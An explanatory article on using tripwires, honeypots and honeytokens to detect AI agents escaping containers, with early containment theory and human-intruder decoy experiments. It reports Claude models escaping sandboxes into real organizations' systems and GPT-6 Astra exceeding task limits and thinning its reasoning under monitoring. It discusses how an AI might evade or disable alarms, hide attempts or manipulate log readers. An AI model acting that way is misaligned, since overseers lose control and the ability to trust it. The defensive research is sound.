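# Tripwires, honeypots and escape detection inside AI containers

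## What are tripwires, honeypots and canaries, and why place them around an AI?

Tripwires, honeypots and canaries are alarms and decoys that show when a person or program has gone somewhere it shouldn't. Computer security teams have used them to detect human intruders for decades, and AI developers now place them in and around the closed environments where AI systems work. Developers use them to find out early if a system is probing the limits of its environment or has already crossed them.

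Suppose a company asks an AI system to fix a failing test in a software project. The system works on a closed-off copy of the project, where it can read files and run commands. While searching, it opens an old backup file and finds a cloud key, the kind of password that programs use to rent storage and computing from a firm such as Amazon. The system doesn't need the key for the repair, but tries it anyway, with a command that would list everything in the company's account. The command returns nothing because the key doesn't give access to anything. An engineer planted it, and the attempt to use it sends her an alert with the time and network address of the request.

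### The terms

An AI system of this sort is an *agent*, a model that carries out a task by running commands and using tools over many steps. Its closed environment is called a *container*, or sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), a post from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines a sandbox by the limits it places on the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Engineers also use "container" more narrowly, for the packaging technique of Docker and similar products. Writing on AI safety usually uses the wider sense, which includes virtual machines (whole computers simulated in software) and any other closed environment.

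*Tripwire* is the broadest term for an alarm, covering any mechanism that watches a running AI and raises an alarm or stops the AI when a set condition holds. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses it for systems that shut an AI down on signs of malfunction or danger, either in the AI's plans or just in how its program runs. A tripwire doesn't need bait planted for the AI to find. For example, it can be an alarm that goes off when code starts running in a part of the machine where it shouldn't.

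A *honeypot* does have bait. It is a decoy system, service or opening with no legitimate use, such as a fake database server on the company's network that no real program contacts. The planted cloud key is a *honeytoken*, which applies the same idea to a piece of data. Zeltser, in *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, describes it as data that exists only to alert its owner when someone accesses it, and lists three classic forms, a user account, a file and a link that no one is supposed to use. A honeytoken is also called a *canary*. Canarytokens, a free service from the security firm Thinkst, generates dozens of types. Zeltser's recipe for a cloud key is close to the case above. The defender creates the key, saves it under a name that suggests an outdated credentials file, and receives an alert when someone tries it on Amazon's service.

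A *deliberate weak spot* is a flaw that the builders of a container leave in it to see whether the AI will exploit it. It might be a network rule that lets too much traffic through, or a folder on the host machine (the computer that runs the container) that the agent can open but should not be able to. The idea dates back to at least 1976, when a United States federal computing standard used the word "entrapment" for planting apparent flaws in a system to detect attempted break-ins.

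Unlike a fake key, a weak spot of this kind can let an agent out of its container. A *nested sandbox* reduces this risk by placing the weak container inside a hardened one, so an agent that leaves the inner container is still inside the outer one. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used this design for SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of containers. Each container runs inside a hardened virtual machine with no path to real infrastructure.

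### Walls, monitors and traps

Containment relies mostly on barriers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of how it confines Claude, which lists process sandboxes, virtual machines, file system limits and controls on outgoing traffic. If no working credential ever enters the sandbox, for example, none can leak from it, whether through a careless user, an outside attacker or a model that finds an unexpected workaround.

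Babcock and colleagues sort containment into three levels by how much it burdens researchers. *Light containment* is simple and convenient enough that researchers will accept it even when they don't expect a dangerous AI; a network firewall is an example. *Medium containment* adds a modest burden, such as erasing what the AI has learned about its researchers between runs. *Heavy containment* needs strong theoretical grounds for holding against a superintelligent AI, for instance by restricting all output to a few yes/no answers in shuffled order. The sandboxes that Anthropic describes for its products are mostly light containment on this scale.

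A trap is a poor substitute for any of these, since it prevents nothing by itself. The planted key in the opening case did not keep the agent away from the company's real cloud account. If a real key had been in the next folder, the agent could have used that one instead. Traps are useful because the walls probably have faults that their builders don't know about. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major virtualization and sandboxing product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities in the previous two years. That search is now old, but the problem remains, and a simple configuration mistake can also open a container. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during security tests and then entered the real systems of three organizations.

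A barrier around an AI can fail without the operators noticing, leaving the AI free to carry on. Even a barrier that holds is weaker if nobody records attempts to get past it, because the AI can try one approach after another and keep its progress. Babcock and colleagues make this point in favour of intrusion detection (software that notices when someone has entered a system or is trying to) in general. With detection in place, the AI's first clumsy attempt can end the run.

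Much detection uses no bait. An operator can instead watch everything the agent does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes automated monitors that search the records of past test runs for sandbox escapes, and a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspect) that blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Such monitoring has wide coverage and can catch misconduct that no one thought to set bait for, but it has to pick out the few bad actions from the many ordinary ones an agent produces.

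Suppose that a company's agents take a million actions in a week and that ten of these are out of bounds. A monitor that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags one ordinary action in a thousand, will produce about 1,009 alerts, of which nine matter. Suppose also that a planted key catches only three of the ten, because the agents responsible for the other seven never encountered it, and that ordinary work sets it off once in a million actions. It will produce about four alerts, of which three matter. The key misses more out-of-bounds actions than the monitor, but each of its alerts is much more likely to be real. The strength of an alert as evidence depends on the ratio between the chance of an alert when something is wrong and the chance of one when nothing is. That ratio is 900 for the monitor (0.9 divided by 0.001) and 300,000 for the key (0.3 divided by 0.000001).

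All these decoys rely on that ratio. If nobody has a reason to touch a thing, any touch is evidence. Help Net Security's *Product showcase* (2026), which presents decoy credentials (honeytokens) sold by the firm GitGuardian, claims that they have a false-alarm rate near zero because their alerts need no interpretation, whereas behavioural detection has to estimate from hints. This is a sales text, and the claim depends on normal engineering work never bringing anyone into contact with the decoy.

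An AI agent can read a decoy by accident. While looking for an error, it may run a command that reads every file in a directory, so the decoy's contents appear in its results even though it wasn't looking for a password. Zeltser reports a similar problem with ordinary office software. Fake links in documentation cause the most false alarms of any honeytoken, because people click on links and automated programs fetch every address they find. He advises placing bait where an attacker expects something valuable and legitimate users rarely look. It also matters whether an agent uses a key or only reads it. An agent can easily read a key during a broad search, but using it takes a command that the task didn't require, which is much harder to issue by accident.

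### Alarm or staged temptation

People put traps around AI systems for two purposes. The same fake key can serve either, which is probably why people often confuse the two.

One purpose is to protect a container in which an agent is doing real work. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) proposes combining honeytokens with inference hooks, which are code attached to the calls made to a model, to detect and stop agents that exceed their scope or escape their sandboxes. An agent doing its assigned work should never touch the bait, so engineers place it well away from any task the agent might receive. False alarms waste their time and make them more likely to ignore the next alert. A single alert is enough reason to stop the run and read the log.

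The other purpose is to learn what a model tends to do. Researchers stage a temptation, as in Anthropic's Siren test, which gives Claude routine tasks in weakened sandboxes. They place the bait where the agent will come across it. The bait has to be something that would help finish the task, because a test with bait that no agent would take would measure very little. The researchers run the scenario many times to find how often the model takes the bait under those conditions. No single run is an emergency, as long as the surroundings are safe. AISI's benchmark tests whether a model can escape a container, but a model may be able to escape and have no tendency to do so. O'Rahilly and Kaviani therefore present their test as a move from "can it escape" to "will it?"

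The terms don't clearly separate these purposes. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (roughly, "Anthropic set 1,700 traps for Claude to see whether it would escape") repeats the security firm Malwarebytes's comparison of Siren to a honeypot. The comparison is fair, but it can lead to two mistakes. One is to treat the rate at which agents give in to a staged temptation as the rate at which they leave their containers in daily use, where most tasks can be done inside and nobody has arranged a reward for leaving. The other is to treat a month without alerts in a working container as a measure of the model's disposition, when perhaps no agent came near the bait.

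### Three ways of crossing a boundary

An alert from the planted key shows that the agent tried the key, but the agent could have done so for at least three quite different reasons.

The agent may have gone beyond the scope of its task, for example by deciding to check the cloud account when it was only asked to repair a test. This can happen even when no barrier stands in its way.

Or the agent may have used a gap to finish the task. Suppose the failing test depends on a file on a server outside the container. The agent has no permitted way to get the file, so when it finds the key, it tries it. Anthropic reports in an engineering post on the risks of agents that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task. It adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write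 down.

In the remaining story, the one that first drew AI safety researchers to the subject, the agent tries to escape human control, either using the task as a pretext or abandoning it. It might use the key to rent a machine and copy itself there, or to switch off the program that monitors it. Babcock and colleagues warned of this sort of AI, which would falsify tests and leave dormant copies of itself in the software built into hardware devices.

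Narrower permissions and clearer instructions should greatly reduce straying. If an agent exploits gaps in its container, the container needs repair, and the agent may also need a way to report that it is stuck. These measures would not be enough against an agent that is trying to get rid of its overseers, because it would look for the next gap.

In most of the cases seen so far, the model strayed or used a gap to finish its task. In its alignment assessment of the incidents it disclosed in July 2026, Anthropic describes Claude's actions as misaligned but narrow in scope. It says the models never turned away from their assigned exercises and never tried to conceal evidence. Anthropic also searched more widely through test records. In the runs that used its own sandbox tooling, it reports finding misconfigurations that models had used, but no case of a model breaking the sandbox boundary to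 reach outside resources. The July intrusions were not harmless to the three organizations concerned, even though the models were on task. These are also a developer's judgements of its own models, and the public record probably leans towards the more innocent kinds of crossing, because an agent trying to escape control would have a reason to hide the attempt.

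## What did the early plans for containing AI ask of tripwires?

The people who first proposed tripwires for AI imagined a system that would try to escape human control and hide the attempt. No such system existed, so they reasoned from what a very capable AI would probably do.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined what looks like the easiest case, an *Oracle AI* that does nothing except answer questions. They concluded that even this design presents considerable challenges, and they criticised various methods of controlling it. A participant in *Superintelligence 13* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, cited the article as a source for several versions of an automatic self-destruct device.

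### Bostrom's tripwires

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, discussed the idea at more length in that book, *Superintelligence* (2014). His tripwire runs diagnostic tests on an AI, possibly without the AI's knowledge, and shuts it down if it finds signs of dangerous activity. The programmers then study the recordings, change the AI's code or its surroundings and restart it. If the fault is too fundamental, they abandon the project. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 13*, a tripwire could test behaviour, ability or content.

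To test behaviour, the builders put detectors around the container, which might pick up attempts to send a radio signal or use computing resources that are off limits to the AI. Bostrom also suggested bait, which he called honeypots. If the designers meant the AI to have no wish for internet access, they could install a fake network socket and see whether it tried to connect. He called this the "Ethernet port of Eden", and it was connected to a shutdown switch. The planted cloud key works similarly, but it usually alerts an engineer, who is responsible for any shutdown.

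Automated tests would measure the AI's abilities at frequent intervals, and the project would pause if the AI improved unexpectedly fast or came close to a dangerous level of skill. Companies later adopted this idea in their policies. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes "tripwire capabilities", abilities that could pose catastrophic risks and so commit a developer to strong precautions. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind. Such a threshold helps only if the developer notices that the AI has reached it before the AI can prevent its own shutdown.

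The most ambitious tripwires would monitor the content of the AI's thinking. They might shut the AI down if the way it represented its final goals changed, or even detect when it first intended to hide its intentions. Bostrom doubted that this would work for every design. Some neural networks store information in a form that doesn't match human concepts, and he thought this might be a reason to avoid them. Developers used neural networks anyway, including for the Claude and GPT models.

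He recommended tripwires as a temporary safeguard during development, but strongly doubted that they could contain a full superintelligence, which might find a way around anything a human had devised. The summary in *Superintelligence 13* adds that tripwires seem only to delay such a system, without making it safe to use.

### A Mario player that leaves its game

Two years later, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy turned the proposal into a list of engineering requirements in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016). The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most mental tasks. Their example is an AGI whose only objective is a high score in the video game Super Mario Brothers.

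The AGI explores the game thoroughly and finds its bugs, which are as much a part of its world as jumping. Human players have already used bugs in Mario games to run their own code and set the score to 2,147,483,647, the largest number that fits in its four bytes. The AGI might do the same and then find that the surrounding test software can record larger numbers. So it looks for another bug, breaks out of the simulated console and runs code on the host server. Each escape has raised its score enormously, and from the server it might discover the internet and all the other Mario games with low scores.

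The AGI in this story need not be hostile to humans. It leaves its container for the same reason that it jumps on a mushroom, and in that respect the example resembles the recent cases in which Claude models used gaps to finish their tasks. It also shows that testing whether an AI is safe to test may itself be unsafe, which is why the authors wanted a container even for experiments.

Babcock and colleagues require a container to have "reliable checks" that shut the AI down when it seems to be operating incorrectly. One check would halt the run and notify the developers if the AI escaped part of its containment or explored somewhere its designers had closed off. The AI should not be able to remove its tripwires or inspect them in detail. Several of the other requirements make an alarm more useful. Developers can trust the logs after an alarm if the AI can't alter them. If repeating a test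 with the same inputs gives the same result, they can rerun it with added instruments to watch the suspicious step more closely.

### Thoughts and execution

In their guidelines of the following year, Babcock and colleagues divide tripwires into two categories. A *semantic tripwire*, such as an alarm that goes off when the AI is planning to deceive its developers, refers to the contents of the AI's thoughts or plans. A *technical tripwire*, such as an alarm that goes off when the AI has modified itself, refers only to how the program runs. The planted cloud key is also technical, because it detects only that someone used the key, not why.

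The paper compares a semantic tripwire to an *assert* statement, a line in a program that states a condition that must hold at that point. A payroll program might assert that no salary is negative and stop if it finds one that is. Babcock writes both technical and semantic tripwires as assertions in the slides for a talk on the subject, *The AGI Containment Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The technical example asserts that the program's data structures aren't corrupt, which a programmer can check with existing tools. The semantic one asserts that the AI is "Not planning to take over the world". To check that, the programmer would have to know where the machine stores a plan and what such a plan looks like.

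Tripwires differ from ordinary assertions in where they should be kept. An assertion can safely sit inside a payroll program because the program won't study it to find a way around it, but an AI might. For example, if a tripwire searched the AI's plans for the address of a forbidden server, an AI that had read the tripwire could call the server something else. The guidelines therefore propose keeping tripwires out of the memory that the AI can read, so that even an AI with unrestricted access to its own memory couldn't look for workarounds.

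According to the 2017 paper, nobody could yet design the tests for a semantic tripwire, because most of the algorithms that a real AGI would use did not exist. The paper advised researchers to work on technical tripwires and on questions of placement that don't depend on the algorithm. One project from the 2016 paper that fits this advice is a tool that inspects a virtual machine from outside and reports any running code that isn't on an approved list.

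### Would an AI disable its alarms?

An AI can't score points in Mario, or pursue any other goal, after someone switches it off. Staying switched on therefore serves almost any goal, and so does gaining access to more resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a general argument of this kind in 2008. It leads to the objection that a capable AI, whatever its final goal, would try to remove or get around a tripwire that could shut it down.

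Babcock and colleagues accept that tripwires would be useless if the AI fully controlled its own hardware. They propose to deny it that control with a container that has internal security boundaries. The AI would run in one compartment and the tripwires in another, which the AI could not read or change, so it could not disable the tripwires or learn in detail what they were.

This moves the problem to the boundaries, and the authors had found serious flaws in every sandboxing product they examined. But the reply can work with imperfect boundaries, as long as the alarm goes off before the AI reaches it. That is why the authors wanted traps and detectors in the outer layers of the container.

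Suppose an agent runs inside a virtual machine on a host computer. If the alarm is a program inside the virtual machine, an agent that gains administrator rights there can find it in the list of running programs and stop it. If the alarm is on the host, the agent has to break out of the virtual machine to reach it, and the alarm is designed to detect that break-out. A planted cloud key keeps the evidence even farther from the agent, because Amazon's computers have recorded the attempt to use it by the time the agent gets a reply.

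Better placement doesn't fully answer the objection, because an AI that suspects a tripwire can leave it alone. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) proposes changing the AI's motive instead. Developers would give an AI the goal of being shut down, and put barriers in its way that they remove once it has done its work. Such an AI would have no reason to disable an off switch. If it got past the barriers early, it would shut itself down, and the developers would learn that it had dangerous abilities. The proposal depends on giving an AI exactly that goal. Goldstein argues that shutdown is easier to define than the plausible alternatives, but a clear definition doesn't guarantee that training will produce the goal.

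### Starting again from nothing

An alarm does more when a full reset follows it, because the AI then loses whatever progress it had made towards a break-out.

Tripwires can make a break-out much less likely. Suppose a break-out takes three steps, and each attempt at a step has a one in ten chance of success. An AI that can retry failed steps without being caught needs about 30 attempts on average. If an alarm catches every failure and a reset sends the AI back to the first step, it must complete all three steps without failing, which happens on average in one run out of a thousand. Even if the alarm catches only half of the failures, the chance of a break-out is still only about 0.6 per cent per run.

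These numbers rest on the assumptions that failed attempts leave some visible trace, which a careful intruder would try to avoid, and that the reset erases everything. The 2016 paper warns that an AI might store information between tests or read deleted files from a disk's free space. It also states that an AI should never be able to rewrite firmware, the software built into hardware devices. MIRI's slides give real examples of malicious software that survives in such places. One stays on a graphics processor through a restart, and another hides in a hard disk's controller and occasionally adds code to programs as the computer loads them.

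### The people who receive the alarm

If each run carries a 0.6 per cent chance of a break-out, an operator who restarts the AI after every alarm and changes nothing should expect a break-out after about 170 runs. Bostrom had warned that even a tripwire that works perfectly adds no safety if impatient managers switch the system back on, or make a token change so that the alarm won't sound next time. Babcock and colleagues add that developers may ignore or disable tripwires that seem to be giving false alarms, "to disastrous effect". Neither text offers a remedy beyond caution and more research, which is a serious gap because the alarm that most needs attention may look just like earlier ones that turned out to be harmless.

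They also suggest that alarms might need to censor the details of what happened, which could make the problem worse. This suggestion comes from research on how an AI might manipulate its keepers. In informal experiments that both papers cite, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked people playing its gatekeeper into letting him out, although they had a financial reason to refuse. An AI that knows an alarm will bring a human to read its log could write the log to manipulate that person. The 2016 paper concludes that above some level of intelligence, even log files need to be handled with great care.

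An alert that copied an AI's output onto an engineer's screen could in principle let the AI out of its container, even without persuading the engineer of anything. MIRI's slides list flaws that let specially formed text run commands on the reader's computer when it is displayed in a terminal program, the text window in which engineers often read logs.

An engineer who sees only that "tripwire 12 fired at 03:14" can't easily tell an attack from a mistake, and is more likely to treat the alert as a nuisance. A reasonable compromise would be to show her a few facts that the AI can't choose, such as which resource it touched and when, and keep the full record on a separate machine for a slower investigation. The guidelines don't resolve this problem.

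### Readable reasoning

Semantic tripwires arrived sooner than early containment researchers expected. These researchers thought the design would require detailed knowledge of an AI's algorithms and data structures. Modern language models remain hard to interpret at that level, but many write out intermediate steps in something close to ordinary English before they act. A person or another model can read this text, called a *chain of thought*, and stop the run if it contains a plan to leave the container.

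In simulated security exercises run by the British AI Security Institute, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning and went beyond them anyway, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. A monitor that read this reasoning in time could have intervened before the model acted. Reasoning transcripts also helped an inquiry into how OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, led the inquiry and wrote that it would have been greatly hindered without them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

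This access may not last. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, contributed to a 2025 paper that called readable reasoning valuable but "fragile". The paper also asked developers to report how readable their models' reasoning was. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, discusses that request alongside the launch of Astra in September 2026. The Stack quotes OpenAI's document on the model as reporting "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability compared to previous models".

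OpenAI measured how well models could alter their written reasoning when told to. According to Financial Express, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra followed such instructions in 60.9 per cent of cases, against 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told that OpenAI was monitoring its reasoning, Astra sometimes wrote much less of it. Some successful simulated attacks contained only commands to tools and no written reasoning, so a semantic tripwire that reads reasoning would have had no text to check.

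OpenAI stresses that the evidence for evasion comes mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary, unrelated text, and it judged Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Astra also received about half as many serious misalignment flags in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is encouraging, but if any of those flags came from reading the model's reasoning, a model whose reasoning is harder to read would receive fewer of them even if it behaved no better.

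The trend probably extends beyond one model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, reports experiments on two warning signs: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its steps, and how well it can control what it writes. Better basic training (measured by how accurately the model predicts text) and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text produced by other models could increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

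A monitor can miss many attacks even when it has plenty to examine. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring missed 20 of 40 specially designed simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

The advice to work on technical tripwires therefore looks sound, although it was based on the belief that semantic ones were out of reach. An alarm on a forbidden connection or a planted key works the same way whether or not the agent explains itself. OpenAI is also investigating *activation monitoring*, which examines the numbers inside the network as it runs. This is closer to the scanning of an AI's thoughts that Bostrom wrote about, and it faces the difficulty he raised about opaque networks.

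### Fake ways out

The early texts cover bait only briefly. Bostrom gave the fake network socket as an example. Babcock and colleagues wrote one sentence on the subject, expecting existing honeypot research to help in designing "tripwired/fake escape paths". They did not describe how an AI would come across such a path, how convincing it would have to be, or how developers should tell an escape attempt from an accident.

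They were also cautious about borrowing from computer security, noting that existing intrusion detection systems assume a significantly different threat, which may limit their use around an AI. The same caution applies to honeypots, because their designers had spent decades trying to fool people rather than AIs.

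## How well have planted traps worked against human intruders?

Security staff have caught human intruders with planted traps since at least the 1980s. For about thirty years, the evidence consisted of stories, each about one intruder and one inventive defender. Researchers then ran large controlled experiments with professional attackers.

### The first baited systems

*Honeypots* (Spitzner, 2003) traces the idea to two such stories, by Clifford Stoll and Bill Cheswick. Stoll's began in August 1986 at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, where an accounting program failed to balance its books because someone had added a user account without a billing address. The staff found an intruder with a system manager's privileges. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how they let him carry on while they traced him. They attached printers to the incoming lines to record his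 keystrokes, and he couldn't detect the printers even with those privileges. Over ten months they watched him attack about 450 computers and enter more than 30.

The trace stalled because the intruder's connections were too brief for telephone technicians to narrow the search beyond one German city. The printouts showed that he had searched for words such as "nuclear" and "sdi" (the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme), so the staff wrote fake memos about computers for SDI research and put them on an obscure laboratory machine. Only the files' owner and a system manager could open them, so an ordinary user would not have set off the alarm by accident.

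The intruder found the planted files and spent more than an hour reading them, which kept him connected long enough for technicians to complete the trace. The files also listed a fictitious secretary from whom readers could request more documents by post. A few months later, a letter addressed to her arrived from someone in the United States, asking for classified information. Stoll and his colleagues concluded that they were watching attempted espionage. Their printers had already recorded what the intruder typed, but the bait also revealed that he had a contact.

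Cheswick's traps at AT&T Bell Laboratories took more work and achieved less. In 1990 he added fake services to the company's internet gateway, along with a bogus password file whose entries, once cracked, read "why are you wasting your time". *An Evening with Berferd* (1992) describes how an intruder tried to get the password file through an old flaw in a mail program in January 1991, and Cheswick sent him the bogus one. When the intruder, whom he named Berferd, came back to create an account, Cheswick simulated the computer's responses by hand. He had to invent rules to keep them consistent, such as that the machine was badly run and very slow. Berferd later sent the machine several commands to erase every file.

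Cheswick and his colleagues then built a "Jail", a closed-off file system with logged connections and tempting files. They removed programs that would have revealed the deception. They did not find it very convincing, but Berferd seemed to blame its oddities on the strangeness of the gateway. Even so, Cheswick concluded that the Jail "was not worth the effort", because it was too hard to get right and never quite secure. He recommended a throwaway machine with real security holes, watched by a second machine that can only listen. A colleague built one, but it never attracted anyone interesting.

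The defenders used the logs to learn about Berferd's methods and warn his other targets, but a researcher in the Netherlands identified him by other means. He could not be prosecuted because hacking was then legal there. Some of the fake services also caught innocent people. One service imitated "finger", which gives information about a computer's users. It received about a dozen requests a day, mostly legitimate, so Cheswick changed it to answer general questions and raise an alarm only when someone asked about particular bogus accounts.

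Neither story can show how often traps work, because probably no one would have written an article about an intruder who recognised the bait and left quietly.

### Decoy records and logins

Decoy data had no common name until 2003, when Augusto Paes de Barros proposed the word "honeytokens" on a mailing list. Spitzner adopted the term in an article for Symantec (2003).

His main example is a hospital that wants to know whether staff are looking at records they have no reason to open. Hundreds of employees may have access to the database, and the rules about who may see which record are so complicated that checking for violations produces many false alarms. The hospital adds a record for an invented patient called John F. Kennedy. No doctor is treating him, so anyone who opens the record is probably browsing.

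A honeytoken can also show where a leak is. In another of Spitzner's examples, the security team emails each senior manager a different false login for a financial server, which is itself a honeypot. If an intruder uses one of the logins, the team knows whose email he has been reading. The records he then opens on the server suggest what he is after.

In *HoneyTokens*, a message to the same community, Spitzner argued that people had paid too much attention to the deception and too little to how few alerts honeypots produce. An organisation that receives 5,000 alerts a day from its other systems might get five or ten from a honeypot, though these figures are only illustrative. He also warned in the Symantec article that a confused employee may trigger an alert, so the defender needs other evidence to establish intent.

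### How honeywords work

Honeywords apply the same idea to stolen passwords, and their chance of catching a thief can be calculated. A well-run website stores only a *hash* of each user's password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but hard to reverse. A thief who steals the file of hashes can still guess millions of passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. He can then log in as the user, and the login looks normal.

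In *Honeywords*, Juels and Rivest (2013) proposed storing several false passwords beside the true one. Suppose Alice's password is "maple-river-58". The site stores 20 hashes for her account, one for the true password and 19 for invented ones such as "cedar-canyon-31". A separate server, the *honeychecker*, records that the true one is number 13.

When someone logs in as Alice, the main server hashes the password they typed and looks for the hash among the 20. If it finds no match, the person has typed a wrong password. The honeychecker accepts the login if the match is number 13, but raises an alarm if it is number 6. Alice has never seen that password, so the person who typed it has probably cracked the stolen file. The site's operators can block the login or, as Route Fifty's *'Honeywords' can dupe password thieves* (2013) notes, let the thief continue into a honeypot.

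A thief who has cracked all the hashes still doesn't know which password is Alice's. If *k* entries are equally plausible, a random guess is right with probability 1/*k* and otherwise sets off the alarm. With 20 entries, he has a 95 per cent chance of setting it off. His chance of getting into two such accounts without an alarm is one in 400.

The calculation depends on all 20 passwords being equally plausible. If the 19 false ones were random strings, the thief would choose "maple-river-58" at once. A thief who can pick out the true password with probability *p* is caught with probability 1 − *p*. If Alice uses the same password on another site whose passwords he has already stolen, *p* is close to one.

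The honeychecker must also stay out of the intruder's reach. According to eWeek's *Polluting Password Files Can Make Attacks Detectable*, Juels and Rivest reasoned that a thief who could steal the password file could probably read anything else on that computer, so they put the honeychecker's secret on a separate, hardened machine. Babcock and colleagues later had the same reason for keeping an AI's tripwires in a compartment that the AI could not read.

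Honeywords work even if the thief knows about the scheme. A thief who knows that 19 of the 20 passwords are false can still only guess which one is real. Most decoys lack this protection, because an intruder who suspects one can look for signs that it is fake. It therefore takes experiments to find out whether a warning makes intruders better at avoiding decoys.

### The Tularosa experiment

The largest such experiment used red-teamers, security professionals who attack an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment's design. Each participant worked alone for a day on an identical copy of a simulated company network with 50 real computers, half running Windows and half Linux. The researchers added 50 decoys to some participants' networks. The decoys answered scans (automated checks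 of which machines are present and what they run) almost exactly as real computers do but did nothing else, so every attack on them failed.

The researchers also added one sentence to some participants' instructions: "There may be deception on the network." This made four groups, with and without decoys and with and without the warning, so some warnings were false. On a second day, the researchers had participants attack a new version of the network under changed conditions to see whether the effects persisted.

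*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) gives the main results. The analysis covers 123 of the 139 participants. The others were excluded mainly because their sessions started late or had faulty data collection. EternalBlue, in the table below, is a well-known attack on Windows computers that would have worked on several of the real machines.

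| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful attacks reported (mean) | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue attempts detected (mean) | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| People seen taking valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Minutes to first decoy alert (mean) | – | – | 20.6 | 11.7 |
| People who tried to log in to a decoy | – | – | 22 | 11 |

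Decoys clearly slowed the attackers. People on networks with decoys reported far fewer successful attacks and named about 23 real machines in their commands on average, against 32 on networks without decoys. The evidence that decoys reduced file theft is weaker. Thirteen people took valuable files on networks without decoys and six on networks with them, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055), although the researchers call it significant in their discussion. They also made many comparisons and left out the non-significant ones for lack of space. A few of the marginal results may therefore be due to chance, though the measures of progress mostly agree.

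The decoys worked even better for detection. Every participant who faced them set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. In a real company, that alert would have given the defenders a chance to act before the first machine was compromised.

Both results depend on the number of decoys. Half of the computers on these networks were fake, and 52 per cent of the commands that contained a machine's address were aimed at a decoy, about what one would expect if the intruders couldn't tell decoys from real machines. An intruder who picks ten machines at random from such a network has less than one chance in a thousand of missing every decoy. An intruder would be much more likely to miss a single fake key among thousands of files.

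The experiment also could not measure false alarms, because the simulated network had no ordinary users. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect few because they think no legitimate person or program would contact a decoy. Cheswick's fake finger service shows that this assumption needs checking in each case. The experiment's most sensitive alert went off whenever a single packet reached a decoy, and on a working network an administrator's own scan could trigger it.

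### Intruders who know about the traps

Decoys can still work when intruders have been warned about them, although many security specialists assumed that deception works only while it stays secret. In the Tularosa experiment, participants who faced decoys and had been warned made the least progress. They set off their first decoy alert after about 12 minutes, compared with 21 for those who had not been warned, and they set off more alerts overall.

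According to the researchers, this happened because the warning sent people looking for the deception. One participant wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception." He reported that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot," and he mistook several real computers for fakes. He was also the only person who correctly identified any decoys.

People who weren't given the warning tended to blame themselves or their tools when an attack failed, and some tried the same attack again and again. Their screens showed 3,015 failure messages from EternalBlue, nearly three times as many as in any other group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

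The table shows that only 11 people in the warned group tried to log in to a decoy, half as many as in the group without a warning. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues attribute the lower number to slower progress rather than to the warned group avoiding suspicious machines, since logins come late in an attack and this group kept setting off alerts throughout the day. The EternalBlue figures support their explanation, because people who were skilfully avoiding decoys should have had more time for the real machines, yet the warned group made the fewest detected attempts.

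Telling people to expect deception had no statistically significant effect when there were no decoys, although a few blamed their failures on traps that did not exist. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues asked participants at the end of the day whether they believed deception was present, and two raters scored the answers from 1 (definitely no deception) to 5 (definitely deception). Decoys raised the average score from 2.19 to 3.60. The warning raised it from 2.58 to 3.21, a smaller difference that could have been chance. A defender therefore probably can't avoid the cost of decoys by announcing them without installing any.

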